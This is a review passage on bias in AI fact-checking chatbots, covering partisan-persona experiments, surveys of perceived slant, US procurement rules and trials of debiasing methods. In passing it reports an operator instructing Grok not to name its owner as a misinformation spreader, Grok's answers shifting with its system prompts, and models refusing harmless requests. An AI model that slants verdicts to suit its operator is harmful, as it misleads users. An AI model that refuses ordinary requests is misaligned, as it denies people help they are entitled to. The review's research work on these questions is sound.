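In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two versions of a GPT-5.1 chatbot. One had a left-leaning persona and searched only left-leaning outlets such as *The Guardian* and *Mother Jones*. The other had a right-leaning persona and searched outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. Both also had to cite professional fact-checkers if possible.

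The researchers ran two experiments with 705 American adults in total. Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5, half of them true and half false. They then asked a chatbot about each headline and rated it again. In the first experiment everyone used both bots, and in the second each person chose one. Trust changed by these average amounts:

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
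|---|---|---|
| True headline, bot was right | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, bot was wrong | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, bot was right | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, bot was wrong | +0.45 | +0.27 |

When a chatbot wrongly labeled a true headline false, readers' trust in the headline fell about as much as it rose after a correct verdict. Readers were somewhat more resistant when the chatbot labeled a false headline true, but their trust in the headline still rose.

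The bot's politics made little difference, but in the first experiment by He and colleagues, correct verdicts on true headlines raised trust less when both the headline and the bot seemed far from the participant's own views. For example, a conservative who read a true headline that favoured Democrats would gain less trust in it from a bot that seemed liberal. There was no such pattern for false headlines.

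The experiments don't show whether people would follow a badly slanted bot as readily, because the partisan bots mostly gave correct answers. The left-leaning bot labelled 88 to 91% of headlines correctly and the right-leaning one 80 to 91%, depending on the experiment and whether the headlines were true. No group rated the headlines twice without a bot, and some people may have changed their ratings because the task seemed to call for it. Participants gave their second ratings straight after the conversation, so the effect could fade.

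When people could choose, 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning bot and 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. X users divide along similar lines between Perplexity and Grok. If the bots give different answers, liberals and conservatives could end up with different facts, even if each group would have believed the other's bot.

A chatbot's familiar name may affect how people respond to its fact-checks more than a slant they have to infer. In a preregistered experiment by Renault and colleagues with 1,592 Americans, fact-checks from Grok and Perplexity made beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. Participants' responses divided by party when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. They may have been reacting to what they know of Grok's owner, Elon Musk, whereas the bots that He and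 colleagues built had no famous owner.

An earlier trial, published by DeVerna and co-authors in 2024, had less encouraging results. Fact-checks from ChatGPT did not necessarily help people tell true headlines from false ones or share more accurate news. However, ChatGPT called only 15% of the true headlines true in that trial, according to He et al., whose own bots could search the web and reached at least 80%. The older result is therefore little evidence of how a good checker affects readers today, though it is still a reason for caution about inaccurate ones.

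### How slanted the answers seem to Americans

Readers also form opinions about a chatbot's politics. In *Measuring Perceived Slant*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall showed 10,007 Americans pairs of answers from 24 language models to 30 political questions, such as whether to abolish the death penalty. The respondents judged which way the answers leaned without knowing which model had written them. Overall, respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as left-leaning.

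The ranking of models changed over time. In the first results, from May 2025, respondents rated OpenAI's models the most slanted and Google's Gemini the most neutral (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). In a later run that covered models up to late summer, Americans rated Grok the furthest left, according to Hall's description of the research in the newsletter *AI's Political Architecture* (Free Systems). Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave the highest quality ratings to answers they considered unslanted.

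The survey is good evidence about impressions, and hiding the model names strengthens it. It provides little evidence about fact-checking, because the researchers deliberately chose questions that depend on values and have no correct answer. A model could sound liberal on the death penalty and still judge claims about crime statistics correctly.

When the researchers gave models a short instruction to take a neutral stance, the answers became more ambivalent, users perceived less slant, and Republicans became slightly more interested in using the models. A different instruction can have the opposite effect.

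### What an operator can change by instruction

A chatbot's operator usually puts instructions, called a system prompt, before every conversation. The model receives this prompt along with the user's question and any search results, so the prompt can affect which evidence the model looks for, how much weight it gives that evidence and how it words the verdict. An instruction to distrust newspapers, for example, could change the verdict on a claim that only newspapers support from "true" to "unclear", even with the same evidence. The operator can change the prompt in minutes without retraining the model.

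xAI has changed Grok's instructions several times. The case closest to fact-checking dates from February 2025, when an update briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. Platformer reports that xAI blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI.

In July 2025, Grok was given new instructions to assume that some information from the media was biased (Fortune, 2025). One of its answers then described electing more Democrats as "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Grok had answered another user's question about the greatest threat to Western civilisation with misinformation and disinformation. Musk promised to fix this by morning, and the answer changed to "low fertility rates" (WUSF, 2025).

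A chatbot can contradict itself within a minute, so single replies are weak evidence of how it generally answers. *The New York Times* tested Grok more systematically, as The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes. Reporters asked it 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, under the different system prompts that xAI had used over time. By July 11, 2025, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

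The test shows that an operator can shift a model's politics by instruction, but not very precisely. One prompt instructed Grok to be "politically incorrect", and The Decoder reports that xAI later withdrew some changes after extreme or offensive replies. But the 41 questions were about opinions, and nobody has published a similar test of verdicts on factual claims. When Bakke and Heggelund slanted only the search instructions, the overall mix of verdicts hardly changed. An instruction about which sources to believe acts on a later step and could have a larger effect.

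These changes also complicate the research on Grok. Renault and colleagues analysed requests from February to September 2025, so their averages combine answers given under several sets of instructions. The survey that found Grok furthest to the left may have tested it without the instructions that the public bot on X receives, which would help explain this surprising result.

### The American rule on purchased models

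The United States government has tried to keep slanted models out of its own offices. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Trump, 2025), which sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy:

- Truth-seeking: a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
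- Ideological neutrality: a model must be a nonpartisan tool. Its developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), Vought, the White House budget director, told agencies how to apply the order. Every new contract for a language model must cover both principles, and agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing rules. National security systems are exempt, though Vought encouraged agencies to apply the guidance to them too.

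Suppliers comply mostly by providing documents. They must provide at least an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and risks, materials for users, and a way to report biased answers. An agency that wants more can ask for the system prompt's guidelines on contested questions, or for tests with matched pairs of political prompts. If a supplier refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. But the guidance doesn't define a biased answer or set a score that a model must reach.

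Both the order and the guidance were in force in early December 2026, and the guidance will lapse in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. The Department of Energy (2026) added the principles to its contracting guidance in May. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon sent its buyers contract templates on October 20 and told them compliance was mandatory.

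The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, has adopted a softer AI contract clause, which took effect on October 19. After industry complaints, the agency dropped the ban on partisan judgements and most mentions of "unbiased AI principles", according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Suppliers must now make "reasonable efforts" to provide factual answers and report within seven days any changes that materially increase bias. The government can still test models for bias and suspend them at any time. The clause is a temporary departure from existing regulations. Formal rulemaking will follow, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October alert from the law firm Wiley.

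The government mainly argues that it has a duty as a buyer. The order, published in the Federal Register (2025), says that the government should hesitate to regulate private AI but must not buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideological agenda. It cites, for example, a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but did so for other races. The Department of Energy adds that neutral systems protect public trust. The survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall gives this claim some support, since people in both parties preferred answers that seemed unslanted.

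Suppliers object that many of them don't control the models they sell. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' group, told the GSA in its comment on the draft that companies that only integrate or use someone else's model cannot guarantee its neutrality (CGP, 2026). Palantir called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for every aspect of another company's AI, as quoted in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The trade group ACT (2026) feared that the principles could cover ordinary choices about training data that every developer has to make. The "reasonable efforts" wording in the final clause partly addresses these complaints.

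Hall argues in Free Systems that the administration has not explained how to define or measure ideological bias, or how to avoid censorship. The June draft of the GSA clause let the government use its own tests without showing them to suppliers in advance, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. Secret tests are harder to cheat on, but whoever writes them decides what counts as neutral. The order's only example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, which American conservatives oppose. Vought's version of the principle omits this example.

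Neutrality and truthfulness can also conflict. Hall recalls that in 2024 Gemini declined to say whether Hitler or Musk's tweeting of memes had done more harm to society, which was neutral in a way but not truthful. An accurate fact-checker may likewise look partisan if one party makes more false claims.

The requirements to disclose instructions are easier to defend than the demand for neutrality. An agency that reads a system prompt can see an order to distrust the media, or to avoid naming the company's owner, without first deciding what a neutral answer would be. However, the guidance allows agencies to ask for this information but doesn't require them to. It also applies only to what the government buys, so it doesn't give the millions of people who ask Grok about a post on X access to its instructions.

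## Trials of methods to reduce bias

A remedy for bias should narrow the gap between groups, keep verdicts about as accurate as before, and still work on claims or models that its developers didn't use when creating it. Few published trials check all of this, and drawbacks are easy to miss. For example, setting a separate confidence threshold for each language made accepted answers about equally reliable across languages, but left Tamil speakers with far fewer of them.

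### Asking for balance

In the German experiment with loaded words, Jakob and colleagues tried the simplest remedy, asking the models to be objective, and found that it did not help.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* reports a more mixed result for a longer instruction. The researchers matched 50 left-coded subjects with right-coded ones, such as gun control with Second Amendment rights, and made the same requests about both, for example to argue that each is wrong. GPT-5.5 judged how even the two answers were in tone and framing, and how helpful each answer was. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 39.3% for balance and 64.3% for helpfulness. When the researchers added the instructions on even-handedness that Anthropic uses on its website, balance rose to 50.8% but helpfulness fell to 52.4%.

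The average of the balance and helpfulness scores hardly changed, and the researchers conclude that prompting alone does not remove the bias. This understates the instruction's effect, because balance improved by more than 11 points. The helpfulness score also rewards a model for writing a one-sided argument on request, which a fact-checker rarely needs to do. But none of the requests asked for a verdict, so the trial does not show whether the instruction would make verdicts fairer.

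### Hiding names

A developer can also remove the speaker's name, party and photograph before giving a claim to the checker. This prevents the checker from using them directly, though dialect or subject matter may still reveal the speaker's identity.

The invented groups A and B illustrate the trade-off. Each has 1,000 claims, of which 400 are false in group A and 200 in group B. A warning sign appears for 60% of false claims and 30% of true ones.

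| Claims with the warning sign | Group A | Group B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 240 | 120 | 360 |
| True | 180 | 240 | 420 |
| Share that is false | 57% | 33% | 46% |

Suppose the checker flags a claim when it is more likely false than true. If it is given the group, it flags all 420 of group A's claims that have the warning sign and none of group B's. If it isn't, it flags nothing. Blinding spares 180 true claims from group A but lets 240 false ones through, and overall accuracy falls from 73% to 70%. Many people would accept that loss of accuracy in exchange for equal treatment.

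Blinding also removes information about individual speakers, which is more useful to a checker than information about their group. For example, an admission of pollution is weaker evidence if the checker doesn't know that the factory's owner made it. Information about the speaker can also help a checker recognize satire. Li and Bakker had their AI note writer look up who wrote each post and how the audience had reacted, so that it would be less likely to correct jokes. It still corrected some, and a blinded version would probably correct more.

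A checker may need the names inside a claim even when it doesn't need the speaker's name. It can judge "the peace agreement allocates five vice-presidents" without knowing who said it, but it needs to know which country's agreement it is. There seems to be no published trial that hides speakers' names from a checker and compares its error rates across groups before and after.

### Stopping a checker from judging by wording

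Training can make a model rely less on a shortcut without removing the information the shortcut uses. The best-studied case concerns FEVER, a collection of claims based on Wikipedia. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on FEVER's claims without any evidence. It chose the correct label out of three 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same label.

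The wording often gave the answer away, because the annotators had made false claims by altering true ones and tended to use the same phrases. Of the training claims containing "did not", 83% had the label "refuted", and for "only ever" the figure was 86%. (Some of the reward models of Fulay and colleagues learned from FEVER, so they may have picked up these patterns too.)

Schuster and colleagues' remedy gives more weight to the exceptions. Each training claim i gets an extra weight α_i of zero or more. For each phrase w and label c, the software calculates the weighted share of claims with that phrase that have that label:

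b(w, c) = sum of (1 + α_i) over claims with phrase w and label c / sum of (1 + α_i) over all claims with phrase w

It then looks for the weights that minimise

sum over all phrases of the largest b(w, c) + λ × size of the weights

The first part is smallest when every phrase is spread evenly over the labels. The second part, whose strength the developer sets with λ, keeps the weights from growing too large. The checker then trains as usual, except that its error on claim i is multiplied by 1 + α_i.

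If a phrase appears in 80 refuted claims and 20 supported ones, giving each supported claim an extra weight of 3, on top of its original 1, makes the 20 count as 80, and the phrase no longer predicts the label. In FEVER, which has three labels, reweighting lowered the share of "refuted" from 83% to 35% among claims containing "did not" and from 86% to 31% among those containing "only ever".

To test the result, the researchers wrote a counterpart for each of 239 pairs of claim and evidence. For example, they matched the claim "Tim Roth is an English actor" and a passage that calls him English with the claim "Tim Roth is an American actor" and a passage that calls him American. Pairing each claim with both passages gives one supported pair and one refuted pair per claim, so a model cannot work out the verdict from the claim alone.

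| Accuracy | Ordinary FEVER claims | Rewritten pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, a language model | 86.2% | 58.3% |
| BERT with reweighting | 84.6% | 61.6% |
| ESIM, an older model | 80.8% | 55.9% |
| ESIM with reweighting | 76.0% | 59.3% |

The gains are small, and 61.6% is still poor for a choice between two labels. The loss on ordinary claims is partly due to the test, which contains the same give-away phrases, so a checker scores higher by using them.

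A later method, from *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019), did better. It pairs the checker with a second model that sees only the claim. The two models predict jointly during training, so the checker can add little by learning what the claim alone already predicts. The developer discards the second model after training. According to the figures in *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020), this method raised accuracy on the rewritten pairs from 56.5% to 66.3% and lowered it on ordinary claims from 86.0% to 84.5%.

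Neither method's FEVER trial measured cultural or political bias, but the trials are indirectly relevant. If one group's usual phrases appear mostly in false training claims, a checker that relies on phrases will too often flag that group's true claims as false. Such shortcuts also occur outside FEVER's invented claims. According to *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), a model trained on the claim alone beat one that also saw an accompanying sentence on two other datasets, MultiFC and Liar-Plus, though the accompanying sentences in those datasets aren't proper evidence.

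### Removing the effect of names

Bias tied to the names of people and places is closer to the group bias that people worry about. *Generalizing to the Future* (Zhu, Sheng et al., 2022) examined news posts on the Chinese platform Weibo. In its data, 3% of the items that mentioned Donald Trump from 2010 to 2017 were fake, compared with 67% in 2018. For Hong Kong, the share fell from 73% to 27%. A classifier trained on the earlier posts could learn to label posts about Trump as real and posts about Hong Kong as fake, and would then do badly on the later posts about both.

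Their method also trains two models together:

1. A name model sees only the people, places and organisations in an item and gives a score r_E. Higher means more likely fake.
2. The detector sees the whole text and gives a score r_P.
3. During training, the software combines them as σ(0.8 × r_P + 0.2 × r_E), where σ converts a score into a chance between 0 and 1.
4. Training minimises the error of this combined prediction plus 0.2 times the error of the name model alone.
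5. In use, the name model is gone and the prediction is σ(r_P).

For a true story about Trump from the earlier period, the name model might give a score of −3, because stories about him were nearly always real, and the detector might give −2. After weighting, the detector contributes −1.6 and the name model −0.6, so the combined score is −2.2, a 10% chance of being fake. Because the name model already accounts for part of the score, training puts less pressure on the detector to learn the link between the name and real stories. But the name is still in the detector's input, so the detector can still learn that link. The researchers therefore also delete or hide some words or names at random during training, each with a probability of 10%.

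The researchers tried the method on five existing detectors, training on older news and testing on news from 2018. On Weibo, the average F1 over real and fake items rose by between 1.1 and 2.6 points. On GossipCop, an English collection, it rose by between 0.1 and 1.1 points. Accuracy stayed the same or improved in nearly every case. They then tested the detectors on ten months of posts from 2021, with 40 real items for every fake one. F1 rose again for all five, although one lost a little accuracy. The best detector went into daily use.

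The researchers tested their method on later news, a strength that most of the other remedies lack. However, they aimed to handle change over time and don't report errors by place or person. It is therefore unclear whether false alarms became less likely for stories about Hong Kong, or whether the whole improvement came from stories about celebrities and phone companies.

### Rewarding balanced answers

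Consistency training, published in May 2026, is the only training method here designed to reduce political slant. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on about 1,000 requests of two kinds.

For half of the requests, the reward depends only on helpfulness. A judging model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores the answer from 0 for a refusal to 5 for a direct and thoughtful answer. For the other half, the same judge first writes a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on the topic, and then places the new answer between them on a scale from 1 to 5:

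reward = balance reward × usefulness reward

The balance reward is highest at 3, the midpoint. The usefulness reward is zero for a broken answer, small for an evasive one and large for a useful one. The two rewards are multiplied. For example, with invented values, a balanced but evasive answer might receive 1 × 0.2 = 0.2, a useful but slanted one 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and a useful, balanced one 1 × 1 = 1. Adding the rewards instead would have given the evasive answer more than half as much as the useful, balanced one.

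| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of tone and framing | 20.9% | 61.5% |
| Helpfulness | 51.6% | 95.1% |
| Equal help with opposing requests (a separate test) | 82% | 98% |

The trained model beat all seven larger commercial and open models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the first two measures. The separate test used prompts that differed a lot from the training requests and a different model as judge, so the result doesn't depend on a single judge. However, the researchers trained only one model.

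For fact-checking, the main doubt is whether the midpoint is the right target. If the left-leaning answer says a vaccine is safe and the right-leaning one says it is dangerous, the midpoint is wrong. The researchers say their method targets only the contested gap between framings and leaves consensus positions alone, but none of these tests measures whether the model still labels claims correctly. They also accept that if the two model answers are lopsided, the trained model will learn to treat a lopsided position as balanced.

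The test's matched subjects, such as *The Guardian* and *The Daily Mail*, raise a similar problem. If one newspaper makes more errors, a fact-checker should treat the two differently, and a perfect score for equal treatment would indicate a fault.

### Checkers for one language

Giving the model better evidence can also help. PolitiFact's summaries raised accuracy a great deal, mostly because they contained the answer, so they don't help with claims PolitiFact hasn't covered. For claims in other languages, a developer can translate them into English, use a multilingual model, or train a checker on local claims.

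Zhang, Guo and Vlachos (2024), in *Do We Need Language-Specific Fact-Checking Models?*, compared these options on CHEF, a collection of real Chinese claims with evidence. This is how often each got the label right, with evidence from the researchers' own search software and with evidence that annotators had picked:

| | Search software | Annotators' evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Google Translate and an English checker | 60.2% | 66.8% |
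| GPT-4 translation and an English checker | 62.4% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo with five worked examples | 69.2% | 73.7% |
| Multilingual checker trained on CHEF | 71.9% | 79.9% |
| Chinese checker trained on CHEF | 74.5% | 81.5% |

Translating the Chinese claims into English worked worst. In one example, a claim that two schoolchildren in Guangdong had been promoted to official posts was translated as saying that they had "raised eyebrows". The multilingual checker came within 3 points of the Chinese one, so training on Chinese claims seems to matter more than having a model built only for Chinese. The tests date from February 2024, and today's models would probably narrow the gaps. The study has no matching set of English claims, so it can't show how far a Chinese checker closes the gap with English.

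Local training data can introduce local bias. In CHEF, 92% of the claims that mention the Ministry of Foreign Affairs are labelled "supported", while claims that mention Taiwan, Japan or the United States tend to be labelled "refuted". Zhang and colleagues suggest that Chinese fact-checkers avoid criticising politics and the economy, and that regulation also discourages such criticism. A checker trained on these labels could learn to favour "supported" for claims that mention the government and "refuted" for claims that mention its rivals.

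The researchers built a Chinese version of the rewritten-pairs test, using GPT-4 to write the new pairs. The Chinese checker got 86.7% of the 250 original pairs right but only 57.8% of the 750 new ones, so it had relied heavily on wording. It still beat the multilingual checker (53.3%) and the translation method (43.7%) on the new pairs, so its lead doesn't come only from learning the labellers' habits. Training on some rewritten pairs reduced the drop. Neither the test nor this training corrects labels that were already wrong, because the rewritten pairs test only whether the checker uses its evidence.

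### Searching in several languages

Coelho and colleagues found that looking claims up in Wikipedia made two of their three models far more likely to answer "unclear". Checking more than one language edition might help, particularly where the editions disagree.

Li, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks*, tested this on 251 disputed territories. They asked models which country each territory belongs to, in the language of each country that claims it. For Ceuta, a Spanish-run city on the coast of Morocco, the languages are Spanish and Arabic. A reference database names one country for each territory. Their measure of bias compares how often a model gives that country in the language of the country in control and in the languages of the other claimants. These are the gaps in percentage points, where zero is best:

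| | No documents | Documents in the question's language | Documents in several languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.7 | 8.9 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.6 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Command-R 35B | 19.0 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.7 | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3 3B | −3.5 | 7.1 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3 1B | 2.8 | 5.4 | 8.2 |
| Command-R 7B | 2.3 | 26.1 | 23.8 |

Giving the four larger models documents in several languages substantially narrowed the gap. GPT-4o's answers in English also agreed with the database slightly more often than without the documents. But the gap grew in two of the three smallest models, and in Command-R 7B it grew tenfold. A developer would therefore have to test the method on the model they use.

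The search was also easier than a real one because it covered only the Wikipedia articles about each territory and its claimants. Even so, GPT-4o classified only about a fifth of the retrieved passages as directly about the dispute.

A model given balanced documents may still give biased answers. In one trial, GPT-4o received only English documents about the Spratly Islands, which six governments claim, so it had the same neutral passage whatever the language of the question. It answered "Vietnam" when asked in Vietnamese and "People's Republic of China" when asked in simplified Chinese.

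A small gap also shows only that answers agree across languages, not that they are correct. GPT-4o mini answered that Crimea belongs to Russia when it had no documents, and to Ukraine when it had them. Russia has controlled Crimea since annexing it in 2014, but much of the world rejects the annexation, so the right answer depends on whether the question is about control or law. For questions like this, a checker would do better to state both facts than to pick one country consistently.

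### Choosing whose judgement counts

Some labels depend on who gives them, and a majority vote then discards the minority's view. A developer can keep the disagreement by training a model to predict the split, for example that 40% of annotators would object to a comment, but this doesn't show who would object. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a system that predicts who would object and lets the operator decide whose view should prevail.

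They used 107,620 social media comments, each of which five people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. The system works as follows:

1. A model learns to predict how each of the 17,280 annotators would rate any comment, from the text, the annotator's past ratings and traits such as gender, race and politics.
2. The operator describes a jury of 12, for example six women and six men, with a third of the seats for Black jurors.
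3. The software draws 100 juries that fit the description from the annotators.
4. It predicts every juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury, and takes the median of the 100 averages as the verdict.

An ordinary classifier's predictions were off by an average of 1.12 points for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators. The new model reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.62, narrowing the gap between the two groups from 0.29 to 0.03. A version given only the annotators' groups had a much larger overall error (0.81, compared with 0.61), because people within a group often disagree.

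The researchers then asked moderators of online communities to design juries. The share of non-white members in the 16 usable juries was nearly three times that among the original annotators, and using these juries changed 13.6% of the verdicts. This figure measures how much the choice of jury matters, but not whether the verdicts improved, because there is no independent answer to whether a comment is toxic.

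Nobody in this trial judged whether a claim was true, and the method suits some parts of fact-checking better than others. It could help decide whether a rumour about an immigrant community is worth checking, or whether a technically correct post is misleading. The answers to such questions may well depend on who is asked, and an operator could reserve half the jury seats for that community. The method is less suited to checking whether article 1.5 of a peace agreement lists five vice-presidents, because the answer shouldn't depend on the jury.

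An operator can also choose jurors to get the result they want. Gordon and colleagues recommend publishing the jury's composition, which would at least let outsiders object. Groups with few annotators remain a problem, because the software can only choose jurors from the annotators in the data.

### Notes written for agreement

De, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *Supernotes*, applied a similar idea to Community Notes, where most proposed notes fail to win enough support from both sides. Their system combines the failed notes on a post into a new one that raters with different views should accept:

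1. GPT-4o mini writes 100 candidate notes from different selections of the existing notes.
2. Filters remove candidates that contain opinions, slanted language or links that the existing notes didn't have.
3. A model trained on 2.1 million past ratings predicts how a random sample of Community Notes raters would judge each candidate.
4. The Community Notes algorithm turns the predictions into a score, and the candidate with the highest score wins.

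The researchers showed 42 Americans, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, the new notes and the best existing notes on 100 posts, without saying which was which. The participants preferred the new notes 75.2% of the time. The new notes had an average score of 0.32, compared with 0.24 for the existing notes.

A note needs a score of 0.40 to appear on X, so the average new note would have stayed hidden. The researchers had chosen posts for which their model predicted a score above 0.40, but picking the highest of 100 predictions tends to select overestimates. The scores may also have been low because each note received only about five ratings, and the algorithm pulls scores based on so few ratings towards zero.

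Results from X itself are less encouraging for notes that people and AI write together. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) examines notes that an AI system revises after people comment on them. Only 1.8% of these reached "helpful" status, compared with 14.1% of notes by AI alone and 9.0% of notes by people. But at least half of the revised notes had five or fewer raters, which is barely enough for a score, so the low figure may be due more to volunteer fatigue than to the quality of the notes.

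### Whether agreement can stand in for truth

De and colleagues did not report checking whether their notes were true, and the filters don't test whether a link supports the sentence it follows. Their opening example corrects a post saying that President Biden would cancel medical debt. The new note states that he lacks the authority to do so alone, "as indicated by" a Supreme Court ruling on student loans. That ruling wasn't about medical debt, so the note presents a legal inference as settled fact, yet raters from both parties could easily approve it.

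Requiring agreement removes some errors much better than others. Imagine 220 proposed notes. Each camp's approval is independent of the other's, and the rates are invented:

| | Notes | Approved by the friendlier camp | Approved by the other camp | Approved by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 100 | 80% | 50% | 40 notes |
| Wrong in a way that suits one camp | 100 | 80% | 10% | 8 notes |
| Wrong in a way that both camps believe | 20 | 80% | 80% | 13 notes |

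If the friendlier camp decided alone, 176 notes would appear and 45% of them would be accurate. Requiring both camps to agree raises accuracy to 66%, but only 61 notes appear, and the rule blocks half of the accurate notes that would otherwise have appeared. Myths shared by both camps also rise from a sixth of the published errors to more than three fifths. Agreement between camps is therefore a reasonable guard against party bias but a weak one against national or cultural bias, which people in both camps may share.

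Li and Bakker's field trial also suggests that raters may approve of a note for reasons other than its accuracy. Raters were more likely to say that AI notes had good sources (58%, compared with 51% for human notes), and the sites cited in the AI notes did have slightly better ratings for factual reporting. But raters called the AI notes incorrect about as often as the human ones, so the AI notes seem to have won approval partly through tone and sourcing.

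That matters more once developers train systems to win approval. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) describes an AI writer that learns from raters and follows "community taste and demand". It reports that AI writers supported 86% growth in the number of notes shown, mostly on posts where no person had proposed one. This is a benefit, because those posts would otherwise have had no correction. But a system that learns what both camps like will also learn to avoid accurate corrections that one camp dislikes. Regularly checking a random sample of notes against primary sources would show how often that happens.

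### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Test | Effect | Cost or open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be even-handed | Paired political requests, one model | Balance up from 39% to 51% | Helpfulness down from 64% to 52%; verdicts untested |
| Hiding the speaker | No direct trial found | Unknown | Loses admissions and signs of satire |
| Reweighting claims by their wording | Rewritten FEVER pairs | Accuracy up about 3 points | 2 to 5 points lost on ordinary claims; no groups compared |
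| Training alongside a claim-only model | Rewritten FEVER pairs | Accuracy up about 10 points | 1.5 points lost on ordinary claims; no groups compared |
| Removing the effect of names | Later news in Chinese and English | F1 up 0.1 to 2.6 points | Almost no loss of accuracy; no groups compared |
| Consistency training | New political requests, one trained model | Balance up from 21% to 62% | Accuracy of verdicts untested |
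| Checker trained on Chinese claims | Real Chinese claims | 12 points more accurate than translation | Needs local labels and can learn their slant |
| Documents in several languages | 251 disputed territories, seven models | GPT-4o's gap down from 9.7 to 1.8 points | Gap grew in two small models |
| Jury learning | New comments rated for toxicity | Error gap between Black and Asian annotators down from 0.29 to 0.03 | Operator can pack the jury; not tried on factual claims |
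| Supernotes | 100 recent posts, 42 people | Preferred 75% of the time | Truth unchecked; average score below X's bar |
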